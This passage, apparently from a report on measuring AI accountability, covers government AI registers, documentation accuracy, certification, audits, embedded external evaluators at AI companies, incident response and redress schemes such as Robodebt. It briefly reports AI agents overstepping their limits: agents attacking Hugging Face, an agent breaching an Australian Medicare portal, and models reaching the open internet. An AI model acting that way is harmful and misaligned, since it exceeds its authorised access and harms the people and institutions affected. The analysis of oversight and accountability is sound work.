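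Another system, Chinook, does not appear in the register under that name. The immigration department has used it to process visa and permit applications, and lawyers and researchers have criticised it for years. The department may have left it out or listed it under another name, but either way someone who has read about Chinook in the news cannot look it up.

The register also does little to make up for the lack of published impact assessments. Canada's directive on automated decisions requires federal bodies to complete and publish an assessment for each system it covers. Das and colleagues cite a separate survey of 303 automated government tools, only 4% of which had a publicly available assessment. Some of the 303 may not have needed one, so the rate of non-compliance is uncertain.

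Das and colleagues describe the result as "visibility without contestability". This is fair if the register is meant to help people challenge decisions, but the government also wanted it to help departments avoid duplicating each other's work, and a list of capabilities is reasonably good for that. None of the fields that Das and colleagues list covers training, error rates or how to complain, so a department could complete every field without telling an affected person about any of these. The lack of information about training therefore doesn't prove that staff have none.

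The United States has a larger inventory, with 3,611 federal uses of AI, of which 445 (12%) are labelled "high-impact" (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). The American inventory counts uses and the Canadian register counts systems, so their totals aren't directly comparable. The "high-impact" label helps journalists decide which uses to examine first, while readers of the Canadian register have to work out which of its 409 entries could harm someone. Such a label also lets an assessor calculate completeness separately for the systems that matter most.

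### Complete but wrong

Suppose the lender keeps a 20-field file on its own system. All 20 fields are filled, so its completeness is 100%. An assessor compares each field with the running system and finds that 14 match, which gives an accuracy of 70%. These are the other six:

| Field | In the file | In the running system |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | January | March |
| Lending rules | Version 6 | Version 7 |
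| Support threshold | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Review time per application | 10 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Retention of logs | 12 months | 6 months |
| Officers' access to credit reports | In the same window | In a separate program |

A supervisor who trusted this file would think review was slower, stricter and easier than it is. A file like this can do more harm than an empty one, because a supervisor would at least ask about blank fields.

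Accuracy should be calculated as the share of all 20 required fields that are correct. If only filled fields counted, the lender could delete the six wrong entries and raise its accuracy from 70% to 100%. Fields that the assessor cannot check, such as a supplier's description of its training data, should have their own category. The assessor should also list the errors that could change a decision, because an outdated telephone number lowers the score by five percentage points, as much as an outdated threshold does.

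Developers and deployers have reasons to make their systems look good. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers may disclose selectively. It proposes aligning a model's card with its acceptable-use policy and licence, so that contradictions are harder to sustain. It also proposes checks by outside auditors and the platforms that host models. Comparing the three documents will expose some errors, but if one company wrote them all, their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate.

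### How documents go out of date

A file can become inaccurate without anyone lying, because the system changes and nobody updates the file. Suppose each of the lender's 20 fields has a 3% chance of going out of date this way every month. If all 20 were correct in January, about 14 would still be correct a year later, on average (20 × 0.97¹² ≈ 13.9).

The lender can measure this from its logs. If it made 20 changes to prompts and models in a year and updated the file within a week for 15 of them, its rate of timely updates is 75%. It could also have its software block any new version until someone has revised the matching field, though a hurried engineer might fill in the field carelessly to get past the block.

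Some changes to an AI system should require more than an update to its documentation. Caputo proposes that American agencies keep a dossier on each AI system behind an administrative action, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. A "material-model-change trigger" would specify when a new version effectively amends the rule the system applies, so that the agency must repeat a legal process. For the lender, a faster search index would probably not count, but a new model that refuses more people with short employment histories might.

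Documents can also change without notice. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) studied the safety frameworks in which AI developers set out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. It traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions and checked whether the developer's own account of each revision disclosed the changes. By a strict standard, 64% of the material changes were undisclosed, and 30% were by a lenient standard that excuses a change if the account mentions the commitment or its general type. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were more likely to leave these out of their accounts (70%) than changes that strengthened one (52%). In nine cases, a developer replaced a file with different text under the same address or version label.

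An AI system did the first round of coding, and Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 cases. No second person coded the cases independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern. Whatever the exact percentages, a simple remedy is for developers to publish a version with every change marked. Readers can then see all the changes, although they still have to work out which ones matter. The lender could do the same with its own file and keep a hash of each version.

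### Testing a document against the system

An assessor can turn most statements in the lender's file into a test.

| Statement in the file | Test |
|---|---|
| The support threshold is 0.85 | Read the setting in the running software |
| Recommendations are 98% accurate | Run the system on applications with known correct outcomes |
| The model ignores postcodes | Change only the postcode and see whether the recommendations change |
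| Officers spend ten minutes on each application | Compare the opening and signing times in the log |
| The file covers every AI tool used in lending | Start from invoices, installed software and interviews with staff |

Suppose the assessor checks the accuracy claim by running 400 past applications through the system, and it gets 380 right, or 95%. The 95% confidence interval is about 92% to 97%, so the stated 98% probably doesn't hold for the lender's applicants. The supplier may still have reported its own test honestly, since that test could have used easier applications or an earlier version of the model.

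The last test has to start with information from outside the file, just as the sample for the reconstruction rate has to come from outside the log. Otherwise a register could score 100% for accuracy while omitting a tool like Chinook.

The lender can run few of these tests on a model it reaches only through a supplier's service. The problem is worse for models that a developer uses only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that outsiders can hardly confirm a report on such models without access to them. It also mentions a recent exception, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation organisation METR access to their most capable internal models.

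### Security and trade secrets

Publishing some information can cause harm. If the lender published exactly how its software detects forged payslips, forgers could use the description to avoid detection. Companies also have self-interested reasons for secrecy. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data, that developers treat their computing resources as a competitive advantage, and that reporting a model's risks could expose them to more legal claims.

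Security is sometimes a weaker reason for withholding information than it seems. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index described how they prevent theft of their models. They included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not disclosing other information. A general description of a safeguard may be of little use to an attacker, though the exact settings could help.

A law can require a company to publish documentation without specifying how much it must reveal. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), they only have to post it on their websites in some form, and enforcement is weak. A developer could therefore comply with a page too vague for anyone to check. California's earlier rules on privacy notices also lacked a standard format,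 and critics called the resulting notices "functionally useless".

One compromise is to write a full confidential version and a public version with the sensitive parts removed. Laws in California and New York already require developers to send confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests basing redacted public reports on these. The lender could do the same with its file. If it withheld four of the 20 fields from the public version, it could still print their titles and the reason for withholding each one. A refused applicant would then know which fields were missing and could ask the supervisor, who has all 20, to check them.

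## Organisational governance: roles, audits and incident response

An accurate file on the lender's system does little good if nobody has to act on it. Suppose the head of credit risk reads that loan officers spend 3.6 minutes on each application and knows that a proper review takes ten minutes. Any change depends on whether she can hire staff or slow the work, and whether anyone above her will ask why if she does neither.

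*Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) presents these arrangements as an hourglass-shaped model, which the researchers tested with a large Finnish financial company. Laws, ethical guidelines and public pressure enter at the top. In the narrow middle, managers turn them into a strategy and a stated tolerance for risk, which designers and developers apply to each AI system at the bottom. For the lender, the law requires effective oversight, managers decide how many missed errors they can accept, and the application developer sets the support threshold to match.

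### Owners and their powers

The hourglass model includes a repository in which every AI system has its own identifier. The lender needs such a list first, since it can't assign an owner to a system that nobody has recorded. It can then draw up a RACI table, a common management tool that shows who does each task, who is accountable for the result, and whom to consult or inform.

| Task | Does the work | Answers for the result | Consulted | Informed |
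|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the support threshold | Data analyst | Head of credit risk | Compliance officer, senior loan officers | All loan officers |
| Switch to a new model version | Application developer | Head of credit risk | Compliance officer | AI committee |
| Suspend the system | Duty manager | Chief risk officer | Nobody | Board, application developer |
| Report an incident | Compliance officer | Chief risk officer | Lawyers, application developer | Board |

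Only one person answers for each task. The duty manager consults nobody before suspending the system, because if he had to reach three departments on a Friday evening, he would probably leave it running until Monday. The application developer is a separate company, so its entries in the table have little force unless its contract contains the same duties.

Counting owners is an existence measure. Suppose the lender uses eight AI tools and has named an owner for each, which gives a score of 100%. An assessor then phones the owners and finds that two have left the company, one did not know she was an owner, and two cannot suspend their tool without a superior's permission. Only three of the eight tools (38%) have an owner who could answer for them. The two owners without authority have what Nguyen and colleagues call nominal responsibility.

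As an effect measure, the assessor could announce an invented fault without warning and time how long staff take to switch to manual processing. At 10,000 applications a month, the system drafts about 60 recommendations per working hour, so a 40-minute delay during a real fault would expose about 40 more applicants to it.

### A committee that can refuse

Many organisations have a committee that approves new AI systems. A charter and minutes show that the committee exists, but the deployments it altered, delayed or stopped are better evidence that it affects decisions. Suppose the lender's committee considered 24 proposals in a year, approved 19 as submitted, attached conditions to four and refused one. It would have changed the outcome in five cases (21%).

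This rate has the same weakness as the override rate. A committee that receives excellent proposals should rarely change them, and one that demands a trivial change to every proposal would score 100%. Managers may also drop a risky idea because they expect a refusal, and the minutes won't record that. An assessor therefore has to read the five cases to see whether the committee's conditions could protect applicants. Requiring a second officer to check refusals of people with short employment histories could do so, but a condition about the layout of the project plan could not. The date of the meeting also matters, because a committee that first sees a system two weeks before launch, after the lender has paid for it, has little choice.

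Two other figures are harder to improve with paperwork. The first is the share of AI tools and major changes that bypassed the committee. The assessor might find from invoices and installed software that 28 went into service that year, but the committee had approved only 23, so five (18%) bypassed it. The second is the share of the committee's conditions that staff carried out, which the assessor can also check. If they met three of the four, the committee changed one deployment only on paper.

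An internal auditor could go further and test the committee by submitting, with the chair's consent, a proposal with a serious hidden defect, much as the lender plants wrong drafts among its officers' files. A single test is weak evidence, but a committee that approved a lending tool with no test results would need to explain its decision. The committee should also be able to suspend a system already in use, since some of the worst faults appear only then.

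### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A management system is a set of policies and procedures that an organisation follows, checks and corrects. ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits, regular reviews by senior management and action on failures to meet the standard. After correcting a failure, the organisation must check whether the correction worked.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes the standard but does not certify anyone. The lender would hire a certification body, preferably one that a national accreditation authority has assessed. A further standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. Certification normally goes as follows:

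1. The auditors read the main documents and decide whether the organisation is ready.
2. They interview staff and examine samples of records to see whether people follow the procedures.
3. The organisation corrects any major failures before it receives a certificate, which usually lasts three years.
4. The auditors return for smaller checks at least once a year, and do a fuller audit before renewal.

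A reader should look first at the certificate's scope. The lender could have its customer-service chatbot certified and print the certification logo on its loan letters, even though no auditor had examined its lending. Even within the scope, auditors rely on samples. If one in ten of the lender's review records were defective and the auditors read ten at random, they would have about a 35% chance of seeing no defective records (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

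An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is reasonable evidence that the organisation had a working cycle of checks and corrections when the auditors visited. It does not show that the model is accurate or that loan officers catch its errors, since the standard doesn't set a level for either. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard sets requirements for processes without specifying how to verify compliance with the Act.

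Their own attempt to fill that gap shows how easily process checks can replace tests. They divide verification methods into controls, such as procedures and documents, and tests, which examine how a system behaves. Five of their seven methods for technical robustness are tests. All seven of their methods for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over and that tamper-evident logs exist, so the lender could pass them all with a detection rate of zero.

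Uptake of certification is hard to measure because the most visible evidence is companies' own announcements, such as those by Amazon Web Services in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. Companies seldom announce failed audits, so nobody can calculate a pass rate from these announcements. The number of certificates also does not show how many AI systems they cover.

### Maturity levels and the GAO framework

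A maturity model grades an organisation on a scale, often with five levels, from improvised work to continual improvement. The idea comes from software engineering, where Carnegie Mellon University developed such a model to help the US military judge its contractors. Microsoft researchers published a maturity model for responsible AI in 2023, with 24 dimensions and five levels.

The levels can help a manager decide what to improve next, but averaging them is risky. Suppose two lenders grade themselves on five dimensions:

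| Dimension | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 5 | 3 |
| Roles | 5 | 3 |
| Documentation | 4 | 3 |
| Testing of human review | 1 | 3 |
| Incident response | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Lender A has the higher average but would probably handle a faulty system worse. The average also gives every step equal weight, though moving from no incident process to a basic one may matter far more than refining a good policy. Publishing the profile, or at least the lowest grade, would be more informative than publishing the average. Self-grading is also a problem, because the department that wrote the policies often decides how mature they are.

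The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an accountability framework for AI in June 2021. It lists 31 key practices under four headings: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each practice comes with questions and with procedures for auditors to collect evidence, which makes the framework more demanding than a checklist that can be completed by answering "yes". GAO also has a legal right to agencies' records, and it reports to Congress, which controls the agencies' budgets.

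The framework does not produce a score, but an assessor could easily make one by counting the practices followed. A lender that followed 26 of the 31 would score 84%, even if the five it skipped were all the practices on monitoring. Reporting results separately for each heading would reveal the gap.

### Who audits, and who may publish

People use "audit" for anything from a colleague's review to an investigation by a regulator. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the American advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, sorts assessments by independence and scope. Independence depends on who controls which systems the assessors examine, what they may ask and whether they disclose their findings. At the low end, an organisation assesses itself. In the middle, a credible outsider with little stake in the result verifies the organisation's claims. High independence requires that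 nobody restrict the scope of the inquiry or how the investigators describe what they find.

An audit's scope can range from exploratory to specific. An exploratory audit of the lender would examine whom its system might harm and how, while a specific one might test whether changing only the postcode changes the recommendation. Specific results are easier to act on, but they cover only the harms someone thought of beforehand. Bogen treats scope and independence as separate choices, so an outsider can run an exploratory audit, and an employee's narrow test can still be useful.

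For the lender, the usual kinds of audit differ mainly in access and control:

| Audit | Who sets the questions | What the auditors can see | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The lender's audit department and board | Nearly everything | The lender |
| Contracted | The lender and an outside firm | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the lender |
| Independent research | The researchers or journalists | Public material, complaints, their own tests | The researchers or journalists |
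| Supervision | The financial supervisor | Whatever the law lets it demand | The supervisor, within confidentiality rules |

The auditors with the best access are often the least free to disclose what they find. Researchers can publish what they like about a lender, but they can't read its logs. The law can give a supervisor both access and independence, but the supervisor may not have enough staff to audit every lender.

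Bogen recommends that auditors disclose their methods and the version of the system they examined, and set the threshold for concern before they run a test. An assessor can check all of this from the audit report. The assessor needs to measure the lender's response to the audit separately. Suppose auditors made 12 findings, the lender reported that it had fixed ten, and the auditors confirmed seven of those fixes when they returned. The lender would report that it had fixed 83% of the findings, but the auditors would have confirmed fixes for only 58%.

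### Evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026 some AI companies tried to give outside evaluators the kind of access their employees have. The idea gained support after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had already moved in this direction by assessing whole companies. METR intends to repeat the exercise whether or not the companies are releasing a model.

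Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR, a nonprofit evaluator, "employee-like access". For an earlier review, Anthropic had supplied METR with internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), six METR staff now have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team, without payment from Anthropic.

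OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presented the company's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary by assessor. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe those two assessors' terms in some detail.

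| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce and Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's risk assessment team | Selected models, evaluations and records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo Research needs OpenAI's involvement before substantive talks with staff not on an approved list |
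| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its text but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential or other non-public information |
| Comments on redactions | METR may say whether they were justified | Both may explain how redactions affected their conclusions |

Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic's categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo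 can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose that. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

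Readers may be unable to check an assessor's conclusions even when the assessor is free to publish them. The first major test came three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR also says Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, which sounds much broader than the narrow categories Anthropic had announced. The two descriptions may refer to separate agreements.

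METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is good practice, and the share of key evidence that readers can see would be a simple measure. An evaluator could also report what share of its access requests the company granted. Transluce has said it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. A high rate could mislead, since an evaluator that wants to be invited back may ask only for what it expects to get.

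Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting its statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it hardly depends on Anthropic for money, though it probably does for access. Gyges is right that a bank cannot send its examiners away, but an evaluator that can publish its complaints still has some power over a company that wants public trust.

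On Bogen's scale, both programmes seem closest to the middle. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for further access, while Anthropic gives METR more freedom to investigate but can still withhold evidence from the public. A forum inside the company may see more than the public does. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee can also hear disputes. The findings that the committee acts on could later be counted in the same way as the lender's refused proposals.

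Access alone does not ensure a sound evaluation. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Standard descriptions would make audit arrangements easier to compare. Transluce plans to document its working conditions according to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) goes further and proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from audits of limited duration to continuous verification that should withstand attempts to deceive the auditor. A level would describe the strength of the evidence, so a thorough audit could still show that the system is unsafe.

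### Finding and reporting incidents

Australia's experience shows why the time to notification is worth measuring. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay was between 63 and 121 days, depending on the exact dates. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Both judgements can be right, because until the government learned of the breach, it could not examine its own logs, warn anyone or know that the effects would be minor.

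Measurements of total delay should also separate the time taken to discover a breach from the time taken to report it. A company that reports a breach on the ninetieth day has a reporting problem if it discovered the breach on the first day, but a monitoring problem if it discovered it on the eighty-ninth. Legal deadlines, such as the AI Act's, often cover only the time between discovery and reporting.

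Suppose a change to the lender's prompt makes its system treat parental leave as a gap in employment:

| Date | Event | Days since the fault began |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The new prompt goes into service | 0 |
| 24 April | A loan officer notices the fault | 52 |
| 25 April | The lender tells the application developer and its supervisor | 53 |
| 8 May | A corrected prompt goes into service | 66 |

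The fault lasted 66 days, even though the lender's time to notification was only one day. If the fault affected 200 applicants a month, it reached about 430 people. Monitoring approvals by type of employment history might have revealed it in the first week.

Detecting incidents can require a very large search. TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cases in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. Companies that search less find fewer incidents, so a rise in reported incidents after monitoring improves may be good news. The lender could also record who found each incident. If applicants and journalists found 15 of its 20 incidents in a year, its own monitoring found only a quarter.

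### From cause to correction

An investigator then has to find the cause, and "human error" is rarely a sufficient explanation. The loan officers who missed the parental-leave fault had 3.6 minutes per file, and the person who changed the prompt may have had no test cases involving leave. A useful incident record includes the condition that let the fault through, so that somebody can change it.

Outside investigators can help, particularly when the company has reasons to prefer a harmless explanation. IT之家 reports that METR was among the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and that it read thousands of log entries on laptops the company provided. In July 2026 METR had outlined the questions that outside investigations of misbehaving agents should answer and the access they might require. Agreeing on this access before an incident would save time and make it harder for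 a company to choose the terms once it knows what the investigators might find.

The most common measure of incident response is probably the closure rate. The lender recorded 20 incidents in a year and closed 18, a rate of 90%. Only six of the 20 (30%) led to a recorded change in a prompt, a rule, a procedure or staffing. In many of the other 12 closed cases, the final entry is "officer reminded to take care".

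Some incidents need no lasting change. If four of those 12 were brief network failures that didn't affect applicants, closing them was reasonable, but the lender left the cause of the other eight in place. A manager with a 90% target has still met it, and might have met it faster by investigating less.

Recorded changes can fail too. Six months after each change, the assessor looks for new incidents with the same cause and finds them in two of the six cases. Four of the original 20 incidents (20%) therefore led to a correction that seems to have worked. With so few incidents, a rise to 25% the next year would be weak evidence of improvement, but the lender can reopen the two failed corrections and the eight cases in which nobody attempted one.

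## Redress: complaints, appeals and penalties

Fixing a fault protects future applicants, but an applicant the lender has already refused still has no loan. To get one, she has to learn that AI was involved, find out why the lender refused her, complain, reach a person who can change the decision and then receive what the lender owes her. She can drop out at any step.

Xia and colleagues count "redressability" as one of three facets of accountability, alongside responsibility and auditability. It involves having mechanisms for repair or compensation, so a lender might earn a "yes" for having a complaints form even if nobody who fills it in ever gets a loan. Measuring each step of the complaints process separately shows where people get stuck.

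| Step | Possible measure | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that AI was used | Notice rate: the share of affected people whom the lender told | The lender |
| Getting reasons | Share of letters with a reason specific enough to contest | The lender, and applicants who kept their letters |
| Complaining | Appeal rate: the share of refusals that people appeal | The lender, and an ombudsman if the complaint goes further |
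| Reaching someone with authority | Share of appeals that reach an officer who can approve the loan; time to decision | The lender |
| Changing the decision | Overturn rate: the share of appeals that succeed | The lender, the ombudsman, the courts |
| Obtaining a remedy | Share of successful applicants who received one; sums paid | The lender's accounts, court records |

The lender holds most of this data, and outsiders see little of it unless a law or a supervisor makes the lender publish it.

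The notice rate is easy to inflate. If all 4,000 refusal letters in a month mention AI on their fourth page, the rate is 100%, but an assessor who phones 100 recipients might find that only 35 knew a model was involved. The duty to give notice varies by jurisdiction. Illinois has required employers to give notice of AI in employment decisions since 1 January 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026), while the EU AI Act's equivalent does not apply yet.

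Caputo argues that people cannot meaningfully contest a government decision unless they can understand the reasons for it and identify who is responsible. A bank's letter refusing a loan can leave out both. If the letter says "you have been in your job for less than six months" rather than "you did not meet our criteria", the applicant can send a contract that proves otherwise. An assessor could test whether the reasons are specific enough to dispute by giving 100 letters to people who know nothing about lending and asking what evidence they would send in reply. US credit rules already require specific reasons, and Article 86 of the AI Act will require "clear and meaningful" explanations.

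Average times to decision often leave out the worst cases. Suppose a lender has decided 360 of 400 appeals in an average of 20 days, and the other 40 have been open for three months. The lender can truthfully report an average of 20 days, because the open cases have no decision date. It could avoid this omission by reporting the share of appeals decided within 30 days of arrival and counting open cases as failures.

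### Reading an overturn rate

A lender refuses 4,000 people in a month. Of these, 400 appeal and 240 win, so the overturn rate is 60%. That rate covers only the people who appealed, so it does not show that most of the 4,000 refusals were wrong.

Suppose the appeal officers decide every case correctly. Then 240 refusals were wrong, which is 6% of the 4,000, and 160 were right. Nobody has looked again at the other 3,600. If all of those were right, the share of wrong refusals is 6%. If all of them were wrong, it is 3,840 out of 4,000, or 96%. The appeals are compatible with anything in between. (In this invented case only 500 recommendations a month are wrong, so the true share must be near the bottom of the range, but the lender does not know that.)

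People with good cases do not always appeal. Some people probably do decide based on the strength of their case, but appealing also takes time, confidence and fluent writing, and someone who deserves a loan may lack all three.

The overturn rate is an unreliable measure of how often the original decisions were wrong, partly because appeals may be decided incorrectly. An applicant may win because she sends a payslip that was missing from her file, in which case the original refusal was right on the evidence available. The lender may also give in to anyone who complains twice. A low overturn rate does not show that the original decisions were right, since a team that rejects every appeal has a rate of zero. A manager with a target for reducing overturned decisions could meet it by rejecting valid appeals.

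The lender can narrow the range by re-examining a random sample of the 3,600 refusals that were not appealed, since it already has results for the 400 that were. Suppose it samples 400 and finds that 12, or 3%, were wrong. That suggests about 108 wrong refusals among people who never appealed and, with the 240 from appeals, about 348 in all. Allowing for chance, roughly 8% to 11% of all refusals were wrong, compared with the earlier range of 6% to 96%.

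Reviewing the sample takes 67 hours at ten minutes a file. As with the blind second reviews, a senior panel would have to confirm each error. The lender would then also know that appeals had corrected about 69% of its wrong refusals (240 of 348). This is a much better measure of its appeals process than the 60%.

### Refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers

The largest set of public appeal data comes from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the public scheme mainly for older people. Nearly all require the insurer's approval before some kinds of treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) analyses the figures that insurers must report to the government.

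In 2024 the insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. About 380,000 appeals therefore succeeded, and about 3.6 million refusals were not appealed. The same arithmetic as for the lender puts the share of refusals that were wrong between 9% and 98%.

LeadingAge, an association of care providers, suggests in *New KFF report more MA prior authorizations appeals remain successful* that people should appeal, based on similar figures for 2023. That is sensible advice for a patient with little to lose, but she can't treat the 80.7% success rate as her own chance of winning, because the people who appealed may have had stronger cases.

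The rate may also be high because the first request lacked the required documents, according to KFF. The patient may then have faced a delay even though the insurer made no mistake. Differences between insurers are just as hard to interpret. Appeals succeeded 95.5% of the time at Centene and 51.0% at Kaiser, where patients appealed only 1.6% of refusals. Centene may make more mistakes, ask for more paperwork or review appeals more generously.

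In 2022 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported on a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Reviewers found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That share is much lower than one might expect from the overturn rate, but if it also held in 2024, insurers would have wrongly refused more than 500,000 requests that year.

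None of these figures measures what AI contributed. Insurers use AI to review requests, but they report totals by contract, without recording which refusals involved AI. Nobody can therefore compare the overturn rate for AI-assisted refusals with the rate for other refusals.

Claims about AI's role in coverage refusals come mainly from lawsuits. One filed in November 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth relied on a program called nH Predict to cut off payment for care after hospital stays, and that the program was wrong 90% of the time. UnitedHealth has denied that the program makes coverage decisions. The 90% figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, so even if accurate, it would not establish how often the program erred.

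Better data may be coming. Since 2026 insurers have had to publish the shares of requests they approve, refuse and approve after appeal, and the government is piloting reports broken down by type of treatment. In January 2026 it also began a six-state test of technologies such as AI for reviewing requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare. Appeal results from that test could be more informative about AI if the government publishes them with the results of a random check of refusals.

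KFF also mentions proposed legislation that would penalise insurers whose refusals are overturned too often. Such a penalty would encourage more careful first decisions, but it would give insurers a reason to reject appeals. Basing the penalty on outside reviews of randomly selected refusals would remove that incentive.

### Robodebt: reversal in bulk

Individual appeals are a poor remedy when one faulty rule affects everybody. Australia's Robodebt scheme used an unlawful method to calculate welfare debts and pursued hundreds of thousands of people for money they did not owe. RNZ (2025) attributes this to a faulty automated algorithm. The algorithm was a fixed calculation, not a model that had learned from data, so the government could identify the affected debts and reverse them together after a court ruled against it.

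The government paid most Robodebt refunds in late 2020, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*. In September 2022 it paid about A$112 million more, calculated much like interest on the money people had repaid. The claimants' lawyers appealed that settlement in 2024, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million as compensation for harm, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Forgiven debts totalled A$1.76 billion, according to The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal*.

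If redress were measured by money returned, it would have looked nearly complete in 2022, four years before the largest compensation payment was approved. The result also depends on which harms are counted. Refunds with interest repay the money taken, but a royal commission found that the scheme had pushed vulnerable people further into debt and caused multiple suicides. Delay matters too, since a person who received a false debt in 2016 could have waited four years for the refund and ten for compensation.

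The number of people who receive a remedy also depends on whether they have to ask for it. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. The class action covered about 450,000 people, according to The Nightly. About 28% of them therefore registered, but this is not a true take-up rate because some of the others may not have been eligible for the new payment. Calculating that rate would require the government to publish the number of eligible people.

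### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 regulates software that scores or selects people for jobs and promotions in New York City. The city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The audit compares how often the tool favours each group. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8. US enforcement agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law doesn't require any particular result.

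For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for employers' audits and notices in late 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found published audits from 18 of the 391 employers (5%) and published notices from 13 (3%). These employers hire Cornell University students, so other parts of the job market may differ.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so the 95% figure does not necessarily mean that 95% of employers are breaking the law. Suppose two firms buy the same program for scoring CVs. One gives the score more weight than anything else, so it needs an audit and a notice, while the other gives the score the same weight as an interview and needs neither. A job seeker who finds no notice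 on the second firm's website cannot tell whether the firm has broken the law, because she cannot see how it weighs the score.

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" and list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The right-hand column applies the law's requirements to each.

| Why a job seeker might find no audit or notice | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
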